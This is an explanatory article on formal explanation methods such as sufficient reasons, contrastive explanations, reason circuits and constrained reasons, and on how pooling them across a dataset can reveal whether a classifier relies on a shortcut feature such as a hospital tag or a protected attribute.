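# Pooling formal explanations across a dataset to detect shortcut features

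## What is a sufficient reason, and what is a shortcut feature?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "disease" or "no disease" for a chest radiograph, or "approve" or "reject" for a loan application. Developers usually fit it to a dataset of labeled inputs and judge it by how often its output matches the labels on further data. A good score does not show what the output depends on. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes cases where it depended on the wrong thing, including pneumonia models that used hospital identifiers, image classifiers that used photographers' tags, and a model of sheet-metal quality that used production speed instead of the forces on the metal.

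An auditor with a trained classifier and a dataset may suspect that the classifier relies on a shortcut feature. The auditor then has to find out whether the classifier uses the feature at all, how often that use matters, and whether it is illegitimate. One approach starts from explanations of single decisions. The best-known explanation tools, such as LIME and SHAP, score each feature by sampling or approximation. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, objects that these tools offer no guarantee, and cites an explanation that fits both a declined loan application and an approved one. Formal explanation treats the classifier as a mathematical function and proves which feature values settle a decision. Each proof covers only one decision, and pooling combines many of them into one statement about the model.

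### A radiograph classifier

Suppose a classifier receives four facts about a chest radiograph, each of them true (1) or false (0): whether the lung shows an opacity (O), a pale patch where there should be air; whether there is an effusion (E), fluid around the lung; whether the image carries a particular hospital's tag (T); and whether the image is bright (B). These are its features. An instance is one complete set of feature values together with the class that the classifier outputs for it, and that class is the decision. The classifier computes

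$$f(O,E,T,B) = (O \wedge E) \vee T$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The output is 1, "disease", when opacity and effusion occur together or when the tag is present. Brightness plays no part.

The auditor's dataset has 100 images. Forty show an opacity, an effusion and the tag, ten show an opacity and an effusion without the tag, and fifty show none of the three. Brightness varies throughout. Suppose also that radiologists diagnosed disease in exactly the images that show an opacity and an effusion. Then the classifier labels all 100 images correctly, and so does a second classifier that ignores the tag and computes only O ∧ E. The two differ only on images that have the tag but not both signs of disease. The dataset has no such images, so the auditor cannot distinguish the classifiers by their accuracy on it.

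### Sufficient reasons

For any one of the forty tagged images, the output stays at 1 as long as O and E stay at 1, whatever the values of the tag T and the brightness. The output also stays at 1 as long as T stays at 1, whatever the values of the other features. The sets {O, E} and {T} are the two sufficient reasons for this decision.

The general definition, in the notation of Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, starts from a function κ that maps every point of the feature space 𝔽 (all combinations of feature values) to a class. Let **v** be the input in question and c = κ(**v**) the decision. A set S of features is sufficient for the decision if

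$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in S} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c$$

This means that every input that agrees with **v** on the features in S gets the same class. The set of all features always passes this test but is useless as an explanation, so a sufficient reason must also be minimal, meaning that it contains no smaller sufficient set. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so to check minimality it is enough to check that removing any single feature makes the set insufficient. A minimal set may still be larger than another sufficient set, as {O, E} is larger than {T}. The "for all" covers every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real radiograph would show, and versions of the definition that cover fewer combinations can give different reasons.

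For the ten untagged images with both signs, {O, E} is the only sufficient reason. For the fifty negative images, the output stays at 0 only if the tag and at least one of the two signs stay absent, so their sufficient reasons are {O, T} and {E, T}. The sets list only features, but a reason also includes their values, so for a negative image {O, T} means "no opacity and no tag". The dataset has no image with an opacity, no effusion and no tag, but such an image would have {E, T} as its only sufficient reason. Ignatiev and colleagues work through this case under other variable names.

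Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, prove two results that support pooling. Every decision has at least one sufficient reason, and two decisions that share a sufficient reason must be equal. A reason found on one image therefore carries over to others. Once the auditor has established that {T} is a sufficient reason for the decision on one tagged image, it is a sufficient reason for the decision on every tagged image, inside or outside the dataset.

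### Contrastive explanations and the duality

A contrastive explanation answers the opposite question: which features would have to change for the decision to change? A set C of features can change the decision if

$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin C} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge \kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c$$

so that some new values for the features in C, with all the others kept, lead to a different class. The explanation is again a minimal set of this kind. For the fifty negative images, {T} is one, since adding the tag turns the output to 1, and {O, E} is the other.

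A set of features is a contrastive explanation if changing their values can change the answer, even if some new values leave it the same. Marques-Silva gives a small rule list that decides from gills, teeth, beak and length whether an animal is a dolphin. For an animal of length 5 with no gills, few teeth and a beak, the answer is yes, and length alone is a contrastive explanation. Changing the length to 4 changes the answer to no, although changing it to 3 leaves the answer as yes.

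Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations determine each other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* by adapting a theorem from Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosis. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. Each sufficient reason is a minimal hitting set of all the contrastive explanations of the same decision, and each contrastive explanation is a minimal hitting set of all the sufficient reasons.

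A sufficient set S must contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If it missed one, changing the features in that explanation could alter the decision while S stayed fixed, so S would not be sufficient. Conversely, if S hits every contrastive explanation, the features outside S contain no complete contrastive explanation, so changing them cannot alter the decision and S is sufficient. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations.

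| Images | O, E, T | Output | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | {O, E}, {T} | {O, T}, {E, T} |
| 10 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | {O, E} | {O}, {E} |
| 50 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | {O, T}, {E, T} | {T}, {O, E} |

In the first row, a set that hits both {O, E} and {T} must contain the tag and one of the two signs, which gives the two contrastive explanations on the right. By the duality, a feature occurs in some sufficient reason for a decision exactly when it occurs in some contrastive explanation for it. Brightness, for example, occurs in neither column.

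The table also shows that editing images without computing sufficient reasons can miss a shortcut. On the forty tagged images, the tag is sufficient by itself, yet deleting it changes nothing because opacity and effusion still determine the decision. An auditor would see the tag's effect only by adding it to the fifty negative images.

### Where the terms come from

The logic is much older than its use on classifiers. In Boolean logic, an implicant of a formula is a conjunction of conditions that makes the formula true, and it is prime if dropping any condition would stop it from being an implicant. The radiograph formula has two prime implicants, "opacity and effusion" and "tag". Its negation also has two, "no opacity and no tag" and "no effusion and no tag". The sufficient reasons for an image are the prime implicants, of the formula or of its negation, that are true of that image. Every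 sufficient reason for any possible image, including those in the table, is therefore one of these four.

In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) brought prime implicants to machine learning under the name PI-explanations. They converted probabilistic classifiers into decision diagrams that give the same output as the originals on every input, then computed the explanations from the diagrams. One of their classifiers predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. Its classification of a single Republican had 30 PI-explanations, the shortest of which contained nine votes, while all its decisions together had only 506.

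The same case study came close to pooling. For each of the 32,256 possible voting records that the classifier labels Republican, Shih and colleagues computed a related kind of explanation, a smallest set of yes-votes that preserves the label when every other yes becomes a no. The most common one consisted of yes-votes on a physician-fee freeze, aid to El Salvador and crime. These were the three issues with the fewest Republican no-votes in the dataset, so counting explanations across decisions pointed to a correlation in the data.

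Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, reached the same notion from abduction, the search for hypotheses that would account for an observation. They treat the feature values as the hypotheses, the classifier as the background theory and the decision as the observation, hence the name "abductive explanation", or AXp. Their method, which they demonstrated on neural networks, needs only a description of the model in constraints that an automated reasoner can handle, not a decision diagram, which can grow exponentially large. Darwiche and Hirth later renamed PI-explanations "sufficient reasons". For Boolean classifiers, "PI-explanation", "abductive explanation" and "sufficient reason" mean the same thing. Some authors use "necessary reason" for a contrastive explanation, but Darwiche and Hirth use it for a decision's only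 sufficient reason.

### Shortcuts, backdoors and protected attributes

Researchers have not settled on one definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in use: a feature that gives high accuracy on familiar data but fails when the data change, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can break. The most useful definition for an audit is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no legitimate connection with the task. The association that makes the feature predictive in those data is called a spurious correlation. In the radiograph dataset, for example, all 40 tagged images show disease, compared with 10 of the 60 untagged ones.

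A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a model given that data may or may not rely on the correlated feature. A model relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes the model's output for at least some inputs. The rival classifier that computes O ∧ E does not rely on the spuriously correlated feature, even though the same correlation is present in its data.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes two origins for such correlations. Some exist in the world. For example, waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, so a bird classifier can rely on the background. Other correlations come from how people collected the data, as when every waterbird photograph carries a photographer's signature. The hospital tag would be the second kind if, for example, one hospital had contributed only its sick patients.

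*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part must carry information about the label that the core part lacks, and during deployment it must carry none. The hospital tag doesn't meet this definition, because opacity and effusion already determine the label and the tag adds no information. But the classifier outputs "disease" for a healthy patient whose image carries the tag. An auditor would want to catch that error, and the tag does count as a shortcut under the task-based definition.

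A backdoor is a spurious correlation that an attacker plants in the training data. The attacker adds a few examples that contain a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, and labels them all with a chosen class. The trained model behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger. In the 2024 survey's terms, the trigger is an input feature with a planted correlation to the label, and Li and colleagues count such a patch among the subtler shortcuts.

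Protected attributes, such as sex or race, are features that, for legal or ethical reasons, should not affect a decision. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) has an example in which a classifier rejects an application from a woman named Alice, and the abductive explanation is that she is female and owns no property. Using a protected attribute can be objectionable even when the model is accurate. If the attribute keeps predicting the label well after deployment, a test that looks only for failure on new data will not detect the problem.

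In all of these cases the output depends on a feature that someone has ruled out, but the function does not contain that judgement. If T in the radiograph formula were renamed from "hospital tag" to "positive biopsy", every sufficient reason and every contrastive explanation would stay the same, and the classifier would look sensible. Similarly, as noted in the survey, if the task in the waterbird case were to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's own features would be spurious. Explanations alone, however many there are, therefore cannot show that a feature is illegitimate. That judgement has to come from the statement of the task, from specialists in the field or from the law. Darwiche and Hirth accordingly take the list of protected features as given and define a biased decision relative to it.

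The judgement also requires features that a person can recognise. The radiograph example assumes that "hospital tag" is a single input, but a real image classifier receives pixels, and a minimal set of pixels seldom means much to a radiologist. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, replace pixels with concepts that they can erase from a model's internal representation of an image. For one picture of a ship, the concept "harbour" was enough to keep the classification, and a person can easily see that a harbour is not part of a ship. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it covers only the erasure of concepts from a chosen vocabulary, not every possible change to the image.

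## When do sufficient reasons prove that a classifier relies on a feature?

Darwiche and Hirth worked out what the sufficient reasons for a classifier's decisions prove about whether it uses features that an auditor has decided it should not use. They call a decision or a classifier biased if it depends on protected features. Their proofs work for any list of protected features, so an auditor can include a hospital tag as well as sex or race.

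"Biased" here means that the output depends on the feature, whether or not that dependence is wrong. Similarly, *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations under constraints, says that if changing only a sensitive feature changes a decision, that is prima facie evidence of discrimination and needs further investigation.

### Complete reasons and necessary features

The complete reason for a decision is the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons. For the forty tagged radiographs it is (O ∧ E) ∨ T, and for the fifty negative ones it is (¬O ∧ ¬T) ∨ (¬E ∧ ¬T), where ¬ means "not". The disjunction loses no information, because its prime implicants are exactly the sufficient reasons. *On the (Complete) Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2022) describes it as a necessary and sufficient condition for explaining the decision. A weaker condition would include properties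 that the instance doesn't have, and a stronger one would leave out some property of the instance that can trigger the decision.

A feature is necessary for a decision if every sufficient reason contains it. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature relevant if at least one sufficient reason contains it and irrelevant if none does. The tag is necessary for the negative radiographs, relevant but not necessary for the tagged positive ones, and irrelevant for the ten untagged positive ones.

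A feature is necessary, meaning that every reason for the decision contains it, exactly when changing it alone can change the decision. If changing it alone cannot change the decision, the other features are sufficient. They then contain a minimal sufficient set, which is a reason without the feature. If changing it alone can change the decision, the other features are not sufficient and neither is any subset of them, so every reason must contain the feature. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) prove this for features with any number of values in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*. This makes necessity easy to test. For a feature with a few possible values, the auditor only has to hold the other features fixed and run the model once for each value.

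This test applies to one feature at a time. Take the classifier (X ∧ Y ∧ Z) ∨ (¬X ∧ ¬Y ∧ Z) and an input where all three features are true. Each feature is necessary, because flipping any one of them changes the output to 0. But flipping X and Y together leaves the output at 1, for a different reason.

### Biased decisions

Let N be the set of unprotected features. A decision on an input **v** is biased if

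$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in N} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge \kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq \kappa(\mathbf{v})$$

so that some input with the same unprotected values gets a different class. Theorem 4 of the 2020 paper connects this definition to reasons: a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains at least one protected feature.

Suppose that some sufficient reason contains no protected feature. It lies inside N, so fixing the features in N fixes the output, and the decision is unbiased. Conversely, if the decision is unbiased, then N is a sufficient set. Removing features from N until no more can be removed without losing sufficiency leaves a sufficient reason with no protected feature. A decision is therefore unbiased exactly when at least one of its sufficient reasons contains no protected feature, which is equivalent to the theorem.

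Darwiche and Hirth illustrate this with a college admissions classifier:

$$(\text{GPA} \wedge \text{exam}) \vee (\text{GPA} \wedge \text{male}) \vee (\text{GPA} \wedge \text{rich})$$

The classifier admits applicants with a good grade point average (GPA) if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected features.

| Applicant | GPA, exam, male, rich | Output | Sufficient reasons |
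|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1, 0, 1, 1 | admit | {GPA, male}, {GPA, rich} |
| Lisa | 1, 1, 0, 1 | admit | {GPA, exam}, {GPA, rich} |
| Heather | 1, 0, 0, 1 | admit | {GPA, rich} |
| Nancy | 1, 0, 0, 0 | reject | {exam, male, rich} |

Both of Bob's reasons contain a protected feature, so the decision to admit him is biased. The classifier rejects Nancy, who has the same grades and exam result. But neither protected feature is necessary for Bob's admission. If only his sex changed, {GPA, rich} would still be sufficient to admit him, and if only his hometown changed, {GPA, male} would be. An auditor who flipped protected attributes one at a time would therefore miss this bias. The bias still follows from the theorem, which only requires each reason to contain some protected feature, even if the feature differs between reasons.

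### Biased classifiers

A classifier is biased if at least one of its possible decisions is biased, including decisions on inputs that nobody has submitted. By Theorem 5, this holds exactly when some decision has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. One such reason is enough, whereas Theorem 4 concerns all the reasons for a single decision.

One direction follows from Theorem 4. A biased classifier makes at least one biased decision. That decision has at least one reason, and each of its reasons contains a protected feature.

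For the other direction, Capdevielle and Cifuentes give an argument that also covers features with many values and classifiers with many classes. Suppose a sufficient reason S contains a protected feature p. Because S is minimal, the rest of S is not sufficient, so some input **y** agrees with the original instance on the rest of S but gets a different class. This input must differ from the instance on p, since otherwise it would agree on all of S and get the same class. If we change only p in **y** to the instance's value, **y** agrees on all of S and its class changes to the original one. The classifier therefore relies on p.

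Lisa's admission has two sufficient reasons. The first, {GPA, exam}, contains no protected feature, so the decision is unbiased, because the classifier would admit anyone with her GPA and exam result. The second, {GPA, rich}, still proves that the classifier is biased, because a good GPA isn't sufficient without the rich hometown. The classifier rejects Nancy, who has a good GPA, but admits Heather, who differs from her only in coming from a rich hometown. The auditor can confirm the dependence by running the classifier on those two applications, without trusting the software that produced the reason.

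Lisa's case also shows that a single decision can have some reasons that contain a protected feature and others that don't. For a whole classifier, this difference disappears when no constraint links protected and unprotected features. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, prove that three conditions are then equivalent: no reason for any decision contains a protected feature, every decision has a reason without one, and changing protected features never changes the output. Such constraints break the equivalence. The two theorems also miss influence that reaches a decision through a proxy, as *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems* (2025) points out.

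### What a collection of reasons can miss

By Theorem 5, if one reason in the pool contains the suspect feature, the classifier relies on that feature somewhere in the input space, however many other reasons omit it. But a pool without the feature does not prove that the classifier ignores it, because the pool may be missing the reasons that contain it.

A second admissions classifier from Darwiche and Hirth considers the exam, GPA, work experience, hometown and whether the applicant is applying for the first time. Only the hometown is protected. Robin and April are both first-time applicants who passed the exam and have good grades and work experience. Robin comes from a rich hometown and April doesn't. The classifier admits both, and neither decision is biased. Robin's admission has five sufficient reasons, three of which include the hometown, which proves that the classifier is biased.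 April's has only two, {exam, first-time, GPA} and {exam, first-time, work}. An auditor who looked only at applicants like April would therefore miss the bias, even after computing every sufficient reason.

By Theorem 4, a sufficient reason that omits the feature proves that the decision it explains was unbiased. To show that the classifier never relies on the feature, the auditor needs such a reason for every possible input, and a dataset seldom contains nearly all of them. With 19 yes-or-no features, there are 524,288 possible inputs.

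The pool can also be incomplete because the software stops after one reason per decision. *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity* (Sonna, Momo and Grastien, 2026) applies the usual greedy procedure to a neural network. The procedure starts with all the features of an instance and tries to drop them one by one, putting a feature back if the decision could change without it. The result depends on the order. On a tagged radiograph, trying O, E, T and B in that order drops both signs of disease, keeps the tag and returns {T}, while trying T first drops the tag and returns {O, E}. With the same model and data, the procedure could return the tag for all forty tagged images or for none of them.

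Trying to remove the suspect feature last makes it more likely to stay in the sufficient reason, but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the classifier is A ∨ (C ∧ T), the suspect feature is T, and all three features are true in the input. If the procedure tries to remove them in the order C, A, T, it returns {A} and misses the other sufficient reason, {C, T}.

### Covers and reason circuits

Even software meant to list all the reasons can leave some out. Many algorithms for simplifying logical formulas look for a prime implicant cover, a set of prime implicants whose disjunction is equivalent to the formula. A cover can omit prime implicants that are redundant for this purpose. Darwiche and Hirth's example is

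$$(X \wedge Z) \vee (Y \wedge \neg Z)$$

which has a third prime implicant, X ∧ Y. The formula doesn't need it, since Z is either true or false and one of the other two then applies. But for an input where all three features are true, {X, Y} is a sufficient reason alongside {X, Z}, and an algorithm based on covers may return only {X, Z}.

This omission can lead an auditor to miss bias or wrongly infer it. If Y is protected, the missing reason is the one that would have proved bias from this input. If Z is protected, the auditor sees a single reason that contains Z and wrongly concludes from Theorem 4 that the decision is biased, even though flipping Z leaves the output at 1. Darwiche and Hirth note that the enumeration algorithm of Shih and colleagues is incomplete because it builds on covers, so the 30 explanations reported for one Republican's classification may not be all of them.

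Their own method computes the complete reason directly. It needs the classifier as a circuit in which every "or" gate branches on one feature, in the form (X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν), and in which the parts joined by an "and" gate share no features. For a negative decision it uses a circuit for the classifier's negation. The method then takes two steps:

1. Consensus adds μ ∧ ν to every "or" gate. The function stays the same, because if μ and ν both hold, the gate outputs 1 whatever X is. The redundant implicants are now available.
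2. Filtering replaces every condition that is false of the instance with 0.

In the example, the circuit branches on Z, so consensus adds X ∧ Y. For the input where all three features are true, filtering removes the part with ¬Z and leaves (X ∧ Z) ∨ (X ∧ Y). This is the complete reason, which contains both sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Hirth call the result a reason circuit.

To check the decision for bias, the auditor replaces every condition on an unprotected feature with 1. The decision is unbiased exactly when the remaining formula is always true. If Z is protected, the formula becomes Z ∨ 1, which is always true. If X is protected, it becomes X, which can be false, so the decision is biased. Both the construction and this check take time proportional to the size of the circuit, even if the decision has exponentially many reasons. Obtaining the circuit from a trained model can take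 much more computation.

### Which radiograph decisions turned on the tag?

Suppose now that the auditor of the radiograph classifier puts only the tag on the protected list.

| Images | Sufficient reasons | Tag in some reason? | Tag in every reason? | Output if only the tag changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 positive, tagged | {O, E}, {T} | yes | no | stays 1 |
| 10 positive, untagged | {O, E} | no | no | stays 1 |
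| 50 negative, untagged | {O, T}, {E, T} | yes | yes | changes from 0 to 1 |

Any one of 90 images is enough to prove that the model can use the tag. But by Theorem 4, only the 50 negative decisions depended on it, even though {T} is a reason for 40 of the positive ones.

Saying that a decision depended on the tag means that changing the tag would have changed the model's label for that image. On the forty tagged images, removing the tag alone does not change the label, and neither does removing only the opacity or only the effusion. No feature is necessary for these decisions, so the auditor could not conclude from this test alone that the model used any of them. The reason {T} shows that the model would label any tagged image as diseased.

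Sonna and colleagues applied the test in Theorem 4 to a whole dataset, a survey of 1,257 people about mental health in technology workplaces. Their neural network predicts from 19 yes-or-no features whether a person seeks treatment. For each prediction, they checked whether there was a sufficient reason that did not include gender, which they coded as male or not male. They found one for 864 predictions. The other 393 were biased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense. In 290 of these, the network predicted that the person would not seek treatment.

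Gender has only two values in this dataset, so the auditor could have obtained the same count of 393 without formal explanations, by flipping each person's gender and running the network again. Formal explanations would help with the other 864 predictions, where the auditor could ask whether gender appears in some reason without being necessary. That question is harder in general. Huang and colleagues show that one sufficiency check settles whether a feature is necessary. Deciding whether a feature is relevant, meaning that it appears in at least one reason, is NP-hard for several families of classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

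The 393 predictions establish that the network relies on gender, but not whether it should. Sonna and colleagues suggest that some of the dependence may reflect real differences in mental health, such as post-partum depression, and that people would have to separate useful personalisation from harmful discrimination.

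## Sufficient over which inputs, and why does the choice matter?

So far, the guarantee of a sufficient reason has covered every combination of values of the other features. Many researchers let those features vary over fewer inputs, because real features are not independent or because checking every combination takes too long. Most of the resulting definitions have one form. Let R be the set of inputs that the guarantee covers. A set S of features is sufficient for the decision on **v** over R if

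$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in R: \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in S} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = \kappa(\mathbf{v})$$

and a reason is a minimal set of this kind. If R is the whole feature space 𝔽, S is a whole-space reason, and one such reason that contains the hospital tag proves that the classifier relies on the tag.

With a smaller R, that proof can fail. The proof takes an input **y** in R that matches **v** on every feature in S except the tag but gets a different class, then changes **y**'s tag to **v**'s value. If the edited input is outside R, the guarantee doesn't cover it, so the proof doesn't establish reliance on the tag. The whole feature space contains every edited input, but a dataset usually doesn't.

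### Two classifiers with the same reasons

When R is a dataset D, the definition gives a dataset-restricted reason. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) study this version in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*. It is practical because the auditor needs only the classifier's outputs on D and can check a set of features in one pass through the data.

The radiograph classifier (O ∧ E) ∨ T, which uses the tag, and the alternative O ∧ E, which ignores it, agree on all 100 images. We assume that each of the three groups of images contains both bright and dark ones, so brightness never helps to determine a decision.

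| Images | Whole-space reasons, tag-using classifier | Whole-space reasons, tag-free classifier | Dataset-restricted reasons, both classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 positive, tagged | {O, E}, {T} | {O, E} | {O}, {E}, {T} |
| 10 positive, untagged | {O, E} | {O, E} | {O}, {E} |
| 50 negative, untagged | {O, T}, {E, T} | {O}, {E} | {O}, {E} |

The whole-space reasons differ between the two classifiers. The dataset-restricted reasons are the same for both, because their definition uses only the outputs on the 100 images, and both classifiers are correct on every image. {T} is a reason for the 40 tagged images under both classifiers, since every tagged image in the dataset gets the output 1. The auditor could compute the last column from the radiologists' diagnoses without running either classifier. A tag in a dataset-restricted reason therefore shows that the tag and the output occur together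 in these data, but not that the classifier uses the tag.

The last column is wrong about reliance in two ways. For the tag-free classifier, it lists {T} as a reason on 40 images, although that classifier doesn't use the tag. For the tag-using classifier, it omits the tag from the reasons for the 50 negative images, which are the only ones whose output changes when only the tag changes. The set {O, T} is still sufficient for those images, because a set that is sufficient over all inputs is also sufficient over any subset of them. But no image in the dataset has a tag without an opacity, so {O} alone is sufficient and {O, T} is no longer minimal.

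Dataset-restricted reasons can also contradict each other. {T} is a reason for "disease" and the absence of an opacity is a reason for "no disease", but a tagged image without an opacity would satisfy both. Amgoud and colleagues find the same problem in a dataset of 101 zoo animals. Giving milk is a reason to classify an antelope as a mammal, having feathers is a reason to classify a crow as a bird, and the definition does not rule out a feathered animal that gives milk. Amgoud and colleagues prove that no method based on a sample can always give every decision a reason, keep the reasons minimal and avoid such conflicts at the same time.

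Giving up minimality can make explanations long. One conflict-free method needs 14 of the 16 features to explain the antelope. Another fits a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on all 101 animals and explains the tree instead. Its reasons are short ("gives milk" for the antelope, "no milk, feathers" for the crow), but the tree may disagree with the classifier on any other animal. An auditor who used this method on the radiographs could end up auditing the tree's behavior rather than the classifier's.

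The conflict between the radiograph reasons is useful, though, because it shows that a healthy patient's image with a tag would distinguish the two classifiers. The auditor can copy the tag onto two healthy patients' images, one bright and one dark, and add the copies to the dataset with the classifier's own outputs, which requires no new diagnoses. The tag then appears in none of the tag-free classifier's reasons, but in the tag-using classifier's reasons for 92 of the 102 images.

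### The case against covering every input

In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) point out a weakness of whole-space reasons. The guarantee must hold even for combinations of values that never occur, such as an unmarried husband, so a reason may have to list both "husband" and "married" even though the first implies the second. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) report the common criticism that absolute guarantees lead to large or uninformative reasons.

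The choice of inputs matters for audits as well as for the length of explanations. If a classifier's output depended on the tag only for images that could never exist, that dependence would never affect a patient.

The remedy is to let R be the set of inputs that satisfy the known constraints between features:

$$R = \{\mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F} : C(\mathbf{x})\}$$

where C(**x**) means that **x** satisfies the constraints. Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, treat the classifier as undefined on all other inputs. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, for example, "drug A and not drug B" shrinks to "drug A". They prove that every whole-space reason contains a reason of this kind, so constraints never make the shortest reason longer.

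Gorji and Rubin tested this on a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injury. The data encode age as seven yes-or-no features, exactly one of which is true for each patient. For one patient, the only whole-space reason had four conditions, two of which excluded the two oldest age groups. Under the constraint that exactly one age feature is true, the patient's own age group could replace both exclusions, giving a reason with three conditions. Among instances with no reason of one or two conditions, the shortest reason had five conditions for 44% without the constraints and 7% with them.

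Yu and colleagues mined their constraints from the training set as if-then rules with no exceptions. On a census income dataset, the average size of the smallest reason for a decision list's output fell from 7.46 features to 3.65, and for a binarized neural network's output from 7.51 to 3.00. Contrastive explanations grew because their counterexamples could no longer include people the rules exclude.

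#### What a constraint does to the two radiograph classifiers

Gorji and Rubin require that classifiers which agree on every permitted input have the same reasons. They also give a simple way to compute those reasons: for a positive decision, the reasons of a formula f under a constraint C are the whole-space reasons of C → f. Suppose the auditor accepts the constraint that a tagged image always shows both an opacity and an effusion. For the tag-free classifier, the combined formula is

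$$[T \rightarrow (O \wedge E)] \rightarrow (O \wedge E) \;\equiv\; (O \wedge E) \vee T$$

because an implication is true whenever its first part is false, and the constraint is false exactly when an image has the tag without both signs. The result is the formula of the tag-using classifier. Applying the same step to the tag-using classifier leaves its formula unchanged, so the positive decisions of the two have the same reasons, including {T}. For negative decisions, both now have the reasons {O} and {E}.

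Whether this is acceptable depends on why the constraint holds. If every tagged image had to show an opacity, the two classifiers would agree on every real image. But the tag only marks a hospital, and a healthy patient can have a radiograph taken there. The constraint just happens to hold in the 100 images, and a program that mines rules from them would find it because it has no exceptions among them.

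Yu and colleagues recognise that mined rules may fail on unseen inputs. Their rules were over 99% accurate on average on held-out data, but held-out images from the same hospitals would probably share the accidental correlation. Their procedure for reporting which rules a reason needs is more helpful here. It first checks whether the reason holds without any rules, which is a test of whole-space sufficiency. {T} passes this check for the tag-using classifier. For the tag-free one, {T} needs rules that link the tag to opacity and effusion, and the auditor can inspect and reject those rules.

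#### What a constrained reason proves

A tag's presence in a constrained reason proves only that knowing the tag helps determine the output among permitted inputs. It doesn't prove reliance on the tag, because the edited input used in the proof of reliance may break a constraint. Cooper and Bousdira's equivalences fail for the same reason when constraints link protected and unprotected features.

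A constrained reason can even contain a value that counts against the decision. Yu and colleagues take a classifier that outputs 1 if at least two of the features a, b and c are 1, and an input where a and b are 1 and c is 0. Under the constraint that a and b must both be 1 whenever c is 0, {c} becomes a sufficient reason for the output 1, even though setting c to 0 can only push this classifier towards 0.

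Gorji and Rubin give a similar example, a decision tree that predicts whether X has three in a row in tic-tac-toe. Under the rules of play, one reason for a positive answer is that the centre, middle-right and bottom-middle squares are empty and the bottom-right square has an O. In a finished game this implies a win for X, even though the reason includes no X. Because the reason relies partly on the rules of the game, an auditor who wanted to know what the tree computes could easily misread it.

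### Coverage, and how the tag disappears

Constraints can also increase the number of reasons. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) describes a classifier that outputs the value of one feature, with a constraint that makes this feature 1 exactly when enough of the others are 1. With 20 other features and a threshold of ten, an input where all the features are 1 has 184,757 reasons: the feature the classifier uses, and each set of ten other features.

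To remove the surplus, they compare how many inputs each reason applies to. The coverage of a set S is the set of inputs in R that share its values:

$$\mathrm{cov}_R(S) = \{\mathbf{x} \in R : x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\}$$

One reason strictly subsumes another if it covers everything the other covers and more. Cooper and Amgoud keep a reason only if no other sufficient set strictly subsumes it. In the example, this leaves only the feature the classifier uses.

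In the radiograph dataset, {T} covers 40 images. Every tagged image shows an opacity, so {O} covers those 40 as well as the ten untagged positive images. {O} therefore strictly subsumes {T}, and so does {E}. Pruning discards {T} and leaves {O} and {E} as the minimal reasons for all 100 images, under both classifiers.

Pruning improves the reasons for the tag-free classifier by removing {T}, which was a false alarm. For the tag-using classifier, it removes the last mention of the tag from the reasons, even though the classifier still relies on the tag.

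Two of Cooper and Amgoud's examples have the same structure. In one, the classifier outputs 1 when a first feature is 0, and a constraint ensures that the first feature is 0 whenever a second feature is 0. They call the reason based on the second feature superfluous, and pruning rightly removes it. In the other, the classifier outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. Pruning removes "pregnant" because "woman" covers more people, even though pregnancy is in the classifier's formula. This does no harm as long as the constraint is true of everyone, but the tag's constraint is true only of the sample.

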